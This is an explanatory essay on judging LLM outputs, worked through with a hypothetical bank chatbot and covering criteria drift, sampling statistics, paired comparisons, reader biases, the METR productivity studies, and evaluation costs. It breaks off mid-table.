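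Sometimes the system does what the developer asked, but the request itself was flawed. Suppose a customer writes that a landlord wants to know their credit score, and the chatbot offers a letter in the bank's name saying that the customer is reliable. This arguably follows the new line, which also covers credit-score questions about a home. The developer was thinking about advice, and realizes on reading the letter that the line needs a limit.

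Once someone notices a problem, the team can turn it into a criterion. A researcher at an educational company told van der Maden and colleagues about "trying to sort of dissect my vibing", which meant working out what was wrong with outputs that seemed bad. Over time, this produced a long list of signs of quality, which the researcher gave to a language model as evaluation criteria. The model was most useful when it pointed to specific strengths and weaknesses, and the researcher still made the final decision. Other researchers have built software that turns impressions like these into measured traits.

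### How criteria change during grading

People often can't write down all their criteria before they have seen some outputs. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which nine practitioners with experience of building with language models tried to build automatic checks. They used a tool called EvalGen for up to 40 minutes and thought aloud as they worked.

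In the task the researchers supplied, GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, had to pick out up to three well-known people or other entities from each of 100 tweets and write a sentence about each entity. The prompt also included an instruction not to extract hashtags as entities. EvalGen suggested criteria for good outputs, which the participants could edit or replace. They then marked individual outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen looked for automatic checks whose results matched their marks.

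The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but had to grade outputs to work out what those criteria were. Shankar and colleagues call the resulting changes "criteria drift". Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and also reinterpreted their existing ones. For example, two participants at first rejected any output in which an extracted entity wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

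The instruction about hashtags was ambiguous. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant did not want Nike in the output at all, while another wanted the word kept without the hashtag symbol. The tool gave both of them the same check, which looked only for the symbol, so it suited the second participant but not the first. A third participant was unsure what to do about hashtags and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

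Two participants graded some outputs before choosing criteria, and both found this helpful. One discovered rules missing from the prompt. Another participant, who had chosen criteria first, said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. Grading can also make people stick to earlier opinions. One participant twice marked an output as bad just to be consistent with previous grades.

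The study had only nine participants, and most used the tweet task they were given instead of one of their own. They may have had looser ideas about tweets than about their own products, which would exaggerate how much their criteria drifted. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, though the sessions were too short to test this. They argue that people adjust their criteria to the outputs, which change whenever someone changes the model or prompt. They compare this to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they find common mistakes.

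Some of this drift is an improvement. The participants who thought harder about hashtags found an ambiguity in the instructions and had to decide what they wanted. The change from "all" to "most" proper nouns is harder to judge, because the participants may have corrected an overly strict rule or may have lowered their standard to what the model could manage.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises a similar question about how much people's criteria really drift and how much people are just reacting to the particular outputs they see. In that study, specialists could use their knowledge to state detailed criteria as soon as they read the prompt. Lay users put more weight on clarity, format and tone in the criteria they developed while reading outputs. Some of the earlier themes became less prominent once people had seen outputs. This is a reason for the bank to ask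 its specialists for essential requirements before they read any replies, and to add criteria for tone afterwards.

Drift also makes it hard to compare one quick check with the next. If this month's replies seem worse than last month's, the developer may simply have become stricter. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) describes a simple correction. The same people rated AI-generated ideas in two waves, with a control idea in both. If a person rated a new idea $r_2$ in the second wave, and their rating of the control idea went from $c_1$ to $c_2$, the corrected rating is

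$$r_2 - (c_2 - c_1)$$

Suppose the bank's developer gives both last month's and this month's replies an average of 6 out of 10. The developer also rates an old reply again as a control, and its rating falls from 7 to 6, which suggests that the developer has become stricter by one point. Correcting for this raises this month's average to 7, so the chatbot has probably improved. In practice, the developer should mix in several old replies, because the rating of just one could change by chance.

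### When fast judgment is reliable

Whether to trust a quick check depends partly on who is reading the outputs. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman and Klein asked when professionals' intuitions are reliable. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under pressure, usually without comparing options. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of judgment, including his own. As a young military psychologist, he had felt sure he could tell which candidates would do well in officer training, but his assessments had almost no predictive value.

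Kahneman and Klein agree that skilled intuition is a form of recognition. A cue in the situation brings back relevant knowledge from memory, and the expert may not know what the cue was. They give the example of nurses who could tell that a newborn was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first, the nurses couldn't explain how they knew. Researchers asked them about specific cases and identified a range of cues, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. A developer who says that a reply "feels off" may also have noticed a real problem, as some of OpenAI's testers did before the company released the GPT-4o update it later withdrew.

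Kahneman and Klein set two conditions for intuition of this kind. The environment has to be regular enough to provide valid cues, and the person needs long practice with quick, clear feedback. A burning building usually shows warning signs before it collapses, and an experienced fire commander has seen many fires. Stock pickers have few such cues to learn, because share prices would already reflect any public information that reliably predicted them. Confidence is a poor guide in either case, because wrong intuitions can feel as convincing as right ones.

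Kahneman and Klein's conditions can also be applied to a software developer who reads chatbot replies. The first condition holds to some extent. A developer who has read thousands of replies from one model can learn patterns in them, such as the kinds of question the model tends to refuse, but some of that knowledge may stop being useful when the team switches to another model.

Feedback varies more. If a reply quotes an overdraft fee, the developer can check it in seconds, but nobody will know for months whether the advice on credit scores helped, and the customer may never tell the bank. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings arrive sooner but are not very informative. A participant who worked on legal research software told van der Maden and colleagues that such ratings could not show which of several possible failures had occurred. Reading many replies without learning what happened to the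 customers is therefore not the kind of practice Kahneman and Klein have in mind.

A person can be skilled at one part of a job and unskilled at another, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise and consider normal. An auditor, for instance, may be good with accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. The bank's developer is probably reliable at noticing a broken format or a strange refusal, but less reliable at judging how a worried customer will take the tone. Estimating how often a fault will occur across thousands of conversations is a separate skill, and the developer gets little practice at it by reading ten replies.

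Misleading feedback can give people unwarranted confidence in their judgment. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and his hunches came true. A developer can make a milder version of this mistake by asking the chatbot only the kinds of question it handles well. Every session goes smoothly, and the developer becomes more confident without learning anything about the questions customers ask.

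An experienced member of the bank's support staff probably judges tone better than the developer, because support staff find out fairly quickly in each conversation whether the customer has understood or is getting annoyed. Developers can get some of the same feedback by writing down which replies they expect customers to object to, then comparing that list with the complaints that come in.

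## What a quick check misses

A developer can judge every reply correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from a quick check. A fault that affects one customer in twenty may not turn up in ten replies. The check also misses faults triggered by kinds of questions the developer never asks. Readers also misjudge some replies, especially wrong answers that are well written.

### How a fault can escape ten replies

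Suppose the bank's chatbot gives a faulty reply to a share $p$ of customers' questions. A question picked at random gets a good reply with probability $1-p$. If the developer picks $n$ questions independently, the probability that all $n$ replies are good is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If 5% of replies have a fault, a developer who reads ten has about a 60% chance ($0.95^{10}$) of seeing nothing wrong. At that rate, a bank with a thousand conversations a day would give about 50 faulty replies daily. To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, the developer would have to read 59 replies.

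In practice, the developer doesn't know $p$ and wants to know how high it could be after a clean result. The usual approach is to find the failure rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

When all $n$ replies in a check are good, the 95% upper bound on the chatbot's failure rate is about 26% for $n = 10$ and about 3% for $n = 100$. Ten good replies are therefore compatible with a chatbot that fails one customer in four. For $n$ above about 30, $3/n$ is a good approximation of the bound.

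| Replies read | Chance of missing a 1% fault | Chance of missing a 5% fault | Chance of missing a 20% fault | Upper bound if all are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 11% | 26% |
| 20 | 82% | 36% | 1% | 14% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% | under 0.1% | 3% |
| 300 | 5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 1% |

A quick check usually finds faults that affect a fifth of replies but often misses those that affect 1%. Whether that matters depends on the fault. A bank can probably tolerate a clumsy opening sentence in 1% of replies, but not a wrong fee.

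The most common error bar is misleading for samples this small. For a pass rate $\hat{p}$ on $n$ questions, it extends $1.96\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$ on either side. If all ten replies pass, its width is zero, as if the chatbot could never fail. If nine pass, it runs from 71% to 109%. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which guarantees accuracy only for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tens of thousands of evaluations with between 3 and 100 questions and found that these error bars were usually too narrow. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true pass rate only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older formula that many statistics packages include. For nine passes out of ten, the Wilson interval runs from 60% to 98%.

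### Ten questions that count as fewer

These calculations assume that the questions are independent. The developer's ten questions probably aren't, because several are variations on the credit-score question. If the chatbot handles one variation well, it will probably handle the others well too, so the extra replies add little information about how it handles other topics.

Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If the questions come in groups of $m$, the variance of the pass rate grows by a factor of about

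$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $\rho$ measures how similar the results are within a group. It is 0 if two questions from the same group are no more alike than any other two, and 1 if they always pass or fail together. Dividing the number of questions by this factor gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems built from templates with many variants each. When a sample had 100 problems from 100 different templates, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across samples. With ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The usual 95% intervals were about as wide for both kinds of sample, so for the second kind they contained the true score only 51% of the time. The estimated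 $\rho$ was 0.74, so by the formula those 100 problems were worth about 13 independent ones.

If the bank's questions were that similar, five versions of the credit-score question would count as 1.3 questions. But the reduction is often smaller. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks, Qiu found that tasks from the same code repository were only slightly more alike than tasks from different repositories, and 40 tasks from two repositories counted as about 26 tasks chosen at random. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found a similar range in reading and mathematics benchmarks, where allowing for related questions made the standard error about 10% larger on one benchmark and three times as large on another.

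Rewording a question is still useful for checking whether the new line works however customers phrase that question, but the developer learns little about overdrafts this way. Similarly, running one question several times shows only how reliable the chatbot is on that question.

### Why comparing two versions takes so many outputs

The developer usually wants to know whether the new prompt is better than the old one, which takes more evidence than finding a common fault. Suppose the old prompt has a true pass rate of 80% and the new one 85%. With small samples, the chance variation in each measured rate is much larger than that five-point difference.

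Researchers usually plan a comparison so that it has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its power), while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The required number of outputs is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the difference in pass rates and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the difference for a single output from each version. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% targets.

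If each version answers its own random sample of questions, the two variances add, so $\sigma^2 = 0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.85 \times 0.15 = 0.2875$ and $n$ is about 900 outputs per version. Because the formula divides by the square of $\delta$, halving $\delta$ roughly quadruples $n$.

The developer can use fewer questions by giving both versions the same ones. Most questions that are easy for one version are easy for the other, and only questions that one version passes and the other fails help to tell them apart. If the versions disagree on a share $d$ of the questions, then $\sigma^2 = d - \delta^2$. Suppose they disagree on 10%, with the new prompt fixing 7.5% and breaking 2.5%. Then $\sigma^2$ is 0.0975, and about 310 shared questions are enough.

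Miller recommends this kind of paired comparison because it increases precision without requiring more questions. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) found that pairing reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15 across 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. Kotawala also reports that a team needs 1,028 shared questions to tell a score of 65% from one of 60% when the two models' results have a correlation of 0.3. A common shortcut with several popular calculators gives 515, which is too low.

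Ten shared questions are far too few to detect a difference this small. In the example with 80% and 85%, the better prompt gets more passes only about 46% of the time, ties about 42% of the time, and gets fewer about 12% of the time.

Even the bank's formal evaluation leaves some doubt. The new prompt improved 15 of the 300 replies and made 6 worse. If the two prompts were equally good, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur about 8% of the time, so the evidence favors the new prompt but isn't conclusive. The bank would need about 600 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point gain with this much disagreement between the prompts. Even on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions, Kotawala found that four of the nine gaps between neighboring models in the top ten were too small to detect reliably.

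### How the best of ten prompts can be no better

Developers often try several wordings and keep the one with the best results. This favors lucky prompts as well as good ones.

Suppose the developer writes ten prompts that all have a true pass rate of 80%, and tries each on 20 fresh outputs. The probability that a particular prompt gets 19 or 20 passes is

$$20 \times 0.8^{19} \times 0.2 + 0.8^{20} \approx 0.069$$

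Suppose a developer tests ten prompts on 20 cases each, and every prompt has a true pass rate of 80%. Each prompt has a 6.9% chance of passing at least 19 cases, so the probability that at least one of the ten does is $1 - (1 - 0.069)^{10}$, or about 51%. On average, the best prompt scores 18.5 out of 20. The developer would report a pass rate of about 93% for a prompt that passes 80% of the time, and would probably attribute the improvement to something in its wording.

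When a team picks the highest-scoring of several candidates, the winning score tends to be too high, partly because of luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured it in automated prompt writing. Small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions, producing four candidates in each round. The software kept the best candidate if it scored higher than the current instructions on a small set of questions, and it reused those questions in the next round. Hu and Tang also measured accuracy on 600 questions not used for selection. The final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on the selection questions than on the 600 when there were 16 selection questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when there were 256.

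Someone editing prompts by hand tries fewer versions than a program can, and may have better reasons for each edit. But they also test on the same few questions, and rarely count how many wordings they tried before one worked.

The same mistake can make a team think it has discarded a good prompt. In a test on detecting toxic comments in several languages, *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) looked at the prompts an automatic optimizer had considered, between 5 and 17 per run. The best of them on the test data seemed to beat the optimizer's final choice by 0.021. The researchers then picked the best prompt on one half of the data and compared it with the final choice on the other half. The estimated advantage fell to -0.001.

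Checking the winner on new questions is therefore a simple way to correct the inflated score. Hu and Tang found that scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias from the measured gain. Individual estimates were still off by about six points, because 64 questions is a small sample too.

### Questions the developer never asks

Reading more replies does not reveal a fault if none of the questions trigger it. Suppose 10% of the bank's customers mention a personal situation, such as a divorce or a new job, and the chatbot fails on half of their questions, for an overall failure rate of 5%. A developer who types only short, direct questions won't see this fault even after a thousand replies. The upper bound of 3% after 100 good replies applies only to the kinds of question the developer asked.

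The proportion of each kind of task also affects the score. Qiu compared drawing tasks at random from SWE-bench Verified with giving each eligible repository an equal chance of selection, whatever its size. The average score was three to four points lower with the second method. The bank's developer has also chosen a mix of questions without checking how often customers ask each kind.

Test questions become less informative with reuse. The developer edits the prompt until the chatbot answers the credit-score question well, so a good answer shows that the editing worked but gives little evidence of how the chatbot handles questions nobody has worked on. The developer may also have read the old answer so many times that any change looks like progress.

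Some favorite prompts become so well known that AI companies could train their models on them. Willison asks each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle as an SVG, an image format written as code, and this has become a common test at model launches. Mehta (2026), in *Recreating Minecraft is Not a Benchmark*, described seeing the same five demonstrations within an hour of an OpenAI release, including the pelican, a one-prompt copy of Minecraft and a ball bouncing in a rotating box. When people asked whether companies were training on the pelican, Willison (2025), in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, answered that they would get caught. The training would be obvious if a model drew an excellent pelican on a bicycle but did notably worse with other animals and vehicles.

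Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, ran that test. Seven models drew every combination of eight animals and six vehicles three times, producing 1,008 images, and an LLM judge rated each image from 1 to 5. The pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd of the 48 combinations. Some combinations are harder to draw than others, so Castillo also estimated whether any model drew the pelican on a bicycle better than expected from its other drawings. No model had a statistically significant advantage.

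The test could have missed a modest advantage, since the intervals extended about 0.6 rating points either way. Castillo also relied on a single judge and did little to check its ratings, and the design can't detect whether a company trains on SVG drawing in general. Willison (2026) praised the work and called the original pelican test "deeply unscientific". Even if no company has trained on the pelican, the test is still only one prompt, and a bank learns very little from it about credit-score advice.

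### Old cases that nobody tries again

The developer is focused on the question that prompted the change, so regressions elsewhere are easy to miss. In the bank's evaluation, 261 questions got passing replies with the old prompt, but 6 of them got failing replies with the new one. A developer who retried ten of those 261 questions at random would miss all six failures about 79% of the time. A developer who tried only new questions could see replies fail but would not know that the chatbot used to answer those questions correctly.

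Anthropic recommends keeping a separate set of tasks that the system already handles and running it after changes. The pass rate on these tasks should be close to 100%, so a decline is a sign that something has broken. Anthropic also recommends turning user-reported failures into test cases.

### When a wrong answer reads well

The result of a quick check depends on the sample size and the choice of questions, even if the reader judges every reply correctly. Readers are also swayed by features of a reply that have little to do with whether it is correct.

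In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 24 professionals 15 reasoning problems, each with an answer and explanation from GPT-5. Eight of the answers were correct. In the other seven, the researchers had changed the final conclusion and left the reasoning intact, so a careful reader could notice that the two didn't match. The participants judged whether each response was correct.

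| Model's answer | Short explanation | Medium explanation | Long explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 72% | 81% | 80% |
| Wrong | 25% | 54% | 31% |

The table gives the estimated chance that a participant judged the answer correctly. At two of the three lengths, people recognized a wrong answer less than a third of the time. The effect of length is uncertain because the study had only seven wrong answers across the three lengths, and the 95% intervals for wrong answers overlap, running from 13% to 42% for short explanations and from 36% to 71% for medium ones. The tendency to accept wrong answers is clearer. The bank's developer knows more about banking than these participants knew about each puzzle, so the developer may do better.

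Experts have similar problems when they compare answers. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 26,804 comparisons by more than 736 clinicians, who chose the better of two answers to a medical question without knowing which model had written which. The clinicians also rated the answers for accuracy and harmlessness on a scale from -2 to +2, where a negative score meant a clinically meaningful problem. The most popular model received a negative harmlessness score in 18% of ratings, while a model near the bottom of the popularity ranking received one in 6.8%.

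Those two percentages are hard to compare because the models did not all answer the same questions. The individual choices provide stronger evidence. The researchers tried to predict each choice from the clinicians' safety and accuracy ratings, and separately from surface features (length and the clinicians' ratings of clarity and completeness). The surface features predicted the choices slightly better. Part of this may be reasonable, since clarity and completeness matter, and a clinician choosing between two equally safe answers has to decide on some other basis. But it means that even a doctor's preference for the new answer is weak evidence that the new answer is safer.

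Length also affects ordinary readers' preferences. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which people chose longer answers disproportionately often, and in which adjusting for length substantially reordered a ranking of models. If the new line makes replies longer, the added length could easily mislead the bank's developer.

The same review covers research showing that whether an answer matched the reader's beliefs was among the best predictors of whether the reader preferred it. This is only indirect evidence about quick checks, because those studies concerned beliefs about the subject of the answer, not a developer's hope that an edit has worked. Still, the developer normally knows which reply came from the new prompt, whereas the clinicians did not know which model they were reading. *What's the Difference?* (2025), a paper on comparing outputs after prompt and model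 changes, cites research showing that the order of two answers can sway people and that people sometimes find patterns in data where none exist. Hiding the labels and shuffling the order takes a few minutes and removes some of these influences.

A model's apparent certainty can also make readers more certain. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports an experiment that 1,364 people completed. Participants became more confident in their own answers after seeing a language model's answer, and the increase was larger when the model also stated its confidence. A developer's confidence in a reply may come partly from how confident the reply sounds.

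Fatigue probably matters little in a check of ten replies, but it could matter in a session of about 100 queries, though the evidence is thin. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labeled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. At first, they gave the same label about 1.4 or 1.5 times in a row on average. By the sixth and seventh batches, the average was between 1.7 and 1.9, and the labelers agreed with one another less. The researchers interpret the longer runs as labeling on autopilot. The pattern was clear in only two of the three people, and labeling sentiment is simpler than judging a chatbot's reply.

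### Feeling faster and being faster

A well-known study by METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research organization, showed that experienced people can misjudge an AI system. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each on average, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI tools.

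The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. Experts in economics and machine learning also predicted reductions, of 39% and 38% respectively.

The developers were reasonably good at estimating time in general. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without, but they misjudged the difference that AI made. Many were also critical of what the tools produced. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

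Later data suggest that the slowdown no longer holds. METR (2026) reported a second experiment, begun in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks the true speedup was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for that reason. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most.

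Developers in the second experiment seem to have had some ability to predict which tasks AI would speed up more. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

Impressions have since become much more favorable. In a survey from February to April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their use of AI, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast. The tools had improved greatly since the trial, so error doesn't explain all of the difference from the earlier results. But METR also examined seven people who had claimed, on two or more questions, that the value of their work had increased at least tenfold. It could see public results for two of them and was confident that both had overstated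 the increase. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

The trial measured time, so it is not direct evidence about how well people judge the quality of outputs. A developer can read a chatbot's reply and judge it directly, but never learns how long a task finished with AI would have taken without it. The trial is more relevant to someone who works with a new model for a few days and concludes that it is better, because that person also lacks a comparison on the same tasks. It shows that such an overall impression can be wrong about the direction of an effect, even in experts who have spent hours with the tool and criticized many of its individual outputs.

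### Whether early changes are large enough to see

Anthropic argues that a small sample is enough early in an agent's development, because changes at that stage often have clear effects. It suggests starting a test set with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, then adding more and harder ones as the agent matures and improvements get smaller.

Larger effects take fewer outputs to detect. If an edit raises the pass rate from 40% to 80%, the formula for separate samples gives a required sample of about 20 outputs per version instead of 900. Checking a fix for a single repeated failure can take even fewer. If the old prompt refused the credit-score question every time and the new one answers it ten times out of ten, the developer can conclude without a statistical test that the new line had an effect.

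Hu and Tang found a similar pattern in their automated loops. On a question-classification task, 75% to 100% of first-round rewrites improved on the one-sentence instructions the model started with. In later rounds, across all the tasks they tested, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were improvements, and the average rewrite made things worse. A small sample is therefore most useful for the first edit to a crude prompt, and becomes less reliable after a few successes have led the developer to trust it.

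Small samples also exaggerated the early gains. When the software accepted a first-round rewrite on the basis of 16 questions, the measured gain was about nine points too high on average. With 256 questions, the overstatement was close to zero. These were small models editing very short instructions, so the exact figures may not apply to a person improving a bank's prompt. The developer can still expect part of a large gain measured on a few questions to be luck, even when the new prompt is better.

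A large average gain can also hide a rare new fault. Suppose the edit that raises the pass rate from 40% to 80% also causes the chatbot to promise a loan in 1% of its replies. Twenty outputs are enough to detect the gain, but about 82% of the time they will contain no such promise.

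## How a formal evaluation is built, what it costs and how often it can be run

To find a fault that affects 1% of replies, the bank needs hundreds of replies and a grading method it can repeat after the next edit. Much of the work comes before anyone runs the chatbot.

### Building an evaluation for the bank

The team starts by deciding what to measure. "Gives customers the help this bank wants to give" is too broad to grade, so the team splits it into criteria that the chatbot can fail separately. The chatbot should answer the right questions and decline the rest, its facts should match the bank's documents, and its tone should suit someone who is worried about money. Anthropic reports that Descript, which makes video-editing software, judged its agent by whether it avoided breaking things, did what the user asked and did it well.

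The team then collects inputs. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The GenAI App Step You’re Skimping On* suggests a few hundred questions of the kind users will probably ask, including some with wrong or missing information. A team without users can have a language model write the questions, but someone has to check them. The bank can start with the real failures that hurt customers most.

Some of these questions should not be used when editing the prompt. For example, when METR measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, its staff adjust the agent's setup on a small development set and then measure performance on a separate, larger set, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

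The next step is to set the criteria. Anthropic defines a good task as one on which two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict. They would probably agree on whether a reply names at least one thing the customer can do to improve their credit score, but probably not on whether it "is helpful".

The bank can test a criterion by having two members of its support staff grade the same 50 replies. Suppose they agree on 45 of them, or 90%. If each passes nine replies in ten, they would agree on 82% by chance alone. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

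$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The result is $(0.90 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82)$, or about 0.44, which is much less impressive than 90%. The team can read the five disputed replies to find which words in the criterion the two people understood differently.

Next, the team labels each question with what a grader needs to know, such as whether the chatbot should answer and what the correct fee is. The team can reuse these labels until the bank changes a fee or a policy. But each time the prompt changes, the chatbot produces new replies, which a person or an automated grader has to grade.

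Anthropic also recommends writing a reference solution for each task, an output that should pass. If the grader rejects it, the task or the grader is faulty.

Finally, someone reads every reply from the current chatbot and sorts the mistakes into kinds. MIT Sloan Management Review describes this step as indispensable and says that users, or someone who can speak for them, should play a central part in it. It also says that teams often skip the step because it takes so long.

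### Choosing graders

Once the team knows what kinds of mistake the chatbot makes, it can choose a grader for each.

| Grader | Time for 300 replies | Cost | Useful for | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program code | Seconds | Almost nothing | Formats, amounts, tool calls, database records | Rejects a correct reply in an unexpected form |
| LLM judge | Minutes | A few dollars | Tone, completeness, agreement with a document | Gives inconsistent verdicts or differs from experts |
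| People | Days | Highest | Specialist or subjective judgments | Disagree with one another and get tired |

A program can check whether a reply contains an email address, or whether the chatbot actually blocked a card in the test database. But a program that looks only for "$35" will reject "thirty-five dollars". Anthropic recommends grading with code wherever it is adequate, using LLM judges where it isn't, and using human graders sparingly as a further check. It also advises teams to grade the result rather than the exact sequence of steps, because agents often find unexpected but valid ways to do a task.

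LLM judges are cheaper than people but can still be expensive. In PaperBench, an OpenAI benchmark, an agent tries to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, and an LLM judge grades the work on 8,316 criteria. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), grading costs $66 per paper with o3-mini as the judge and about $830 with o1. Grading all 20 papers with o1 would cost about $16,600, roughly twice as much as the agent's model calls.

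A judge may also favor models from its own family. The *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, describes an office-work benchmark that uses panels of three judges from different developers. One judge from the panel decides each check, so no single judge's preferences affect every check.

### Repeated trials

Because replies vary from run to run, the team asks each question several times, and each of these trials should start from the same state. If the chatbot blocks a test customer's card in one trial, for example, the team has to unblock it before the next.

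Two measures summarize repeated trials. If each trial of a task succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in $k$ trials, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed. With a 75% success rate per trial, pass@3 is about 98% and pass^3 is about 42%.

Pass@k suits a coding tool that can propose several solutions and use tests to find one that works. Pass^k is more relevant to the bank, because each customer usually gets one reply and expects it to be right. A chatbot that answers a question correctly 75% of the time has a 42% chance of answering it correctly for three customers in a row.

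The team should calculate pass^k for each question and then average the results. Suppose half the bank's questions always get good replies and the other half get them half the time. The average pass^3 is $(1 + 0.5^3)/2$, or about 56%, whereas cubing the average success rate of 75% would give about 42%.

Success rates vary widely from task to task. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Hugging Face cites a similar result from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, where the success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed on all eight runs of a task. If every task had a 60% success rate, the second figure would have been below 2%.

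### Turning grades into a score

An answer can meet some criteria and fail others, so the team needs a rule for combining the results. In GDP.pdf, a benchmark that Artificial Analysis uses to test models on long professional documents, an answer passes only if it meets every criterion. Each task has about 13 criteria, so a model that met each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about half the tasks.

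Other rules give partial credit. In a benchmark of office software, Artificial Analysis scores a model by the percentage of objectives it completes, but gives it zero if it breaks something it should have left alone. The bank could similarly give partial credit for tone and completeness, but no credit to a reply that mentions a made-up fee.

The team should report enough for someone else to repeat the measurement. Artificial Analysis publishes the number of tasks and repeats, the grader, the weights and the temperature for its evaluations. The bank's report would also need the exact prompt and model version, an error bar and a list of the questions that went from pass to fail.

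### Design and labor

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) report in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that setting up a single existing agent benchmark could take a person-week before they built shared software for it. A new evaluation also needs questions, labels and criteria. Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that raising scores is expensive but much better understood than creating meaningful benchmarks for the most advanced models.

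The bank pays most of its design costs once but pays for grading every time. If two raters each spend three minutes on each of 300 replies, one evaluation takes

$$300 \times 2 \times 3 = 1{,}800 \text{ minutes} = 30 \text{ hours}$$

A team that makes 40 prompt changes a month and has raters grade 300 replies after each one needs 1,200 hours of grading a month, the full-time work of seven or eight people. Running three trials per question would triple that. With one trial per question, if code can grade 200 of the 300 replies, the raters need only ten hours per evaluation, which is still 400 hours a month.

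Suppose raters cost the bank $50 an hour. Human grading then costs $1,500 for one evaluation and $60,000 for 40.

### Computing costs

Computing costs much less for a simple chatbot. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* lists this OpenAI model, one of the more expensive ones, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Suppose each of the bank's questions needs 2,000 input tokens, including the system prompt and documents, and 1,000 output tokens, including reasoning that the customer doesn't see. Running all 300 questions would cost $21. At the same prices, an LLM judge that reads 1,000 tokens and writes 200 for each reply would add $6, for a total of $27.

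Agents cost more to evaluate because they call the model many times on each task. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs covering nine models and nine benchmarks. Hugging Face estimates that running everything eight times would have cost about $320,000. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running a single agent on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks at roughly $800.

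In June 2026, Shi, Sun and colleagues collected prices for one pass through five benchmarks, using the same agent software with three different models (*EarlyEval*, 2026).

| Benchmark | Cheapest model | Most expensive model | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
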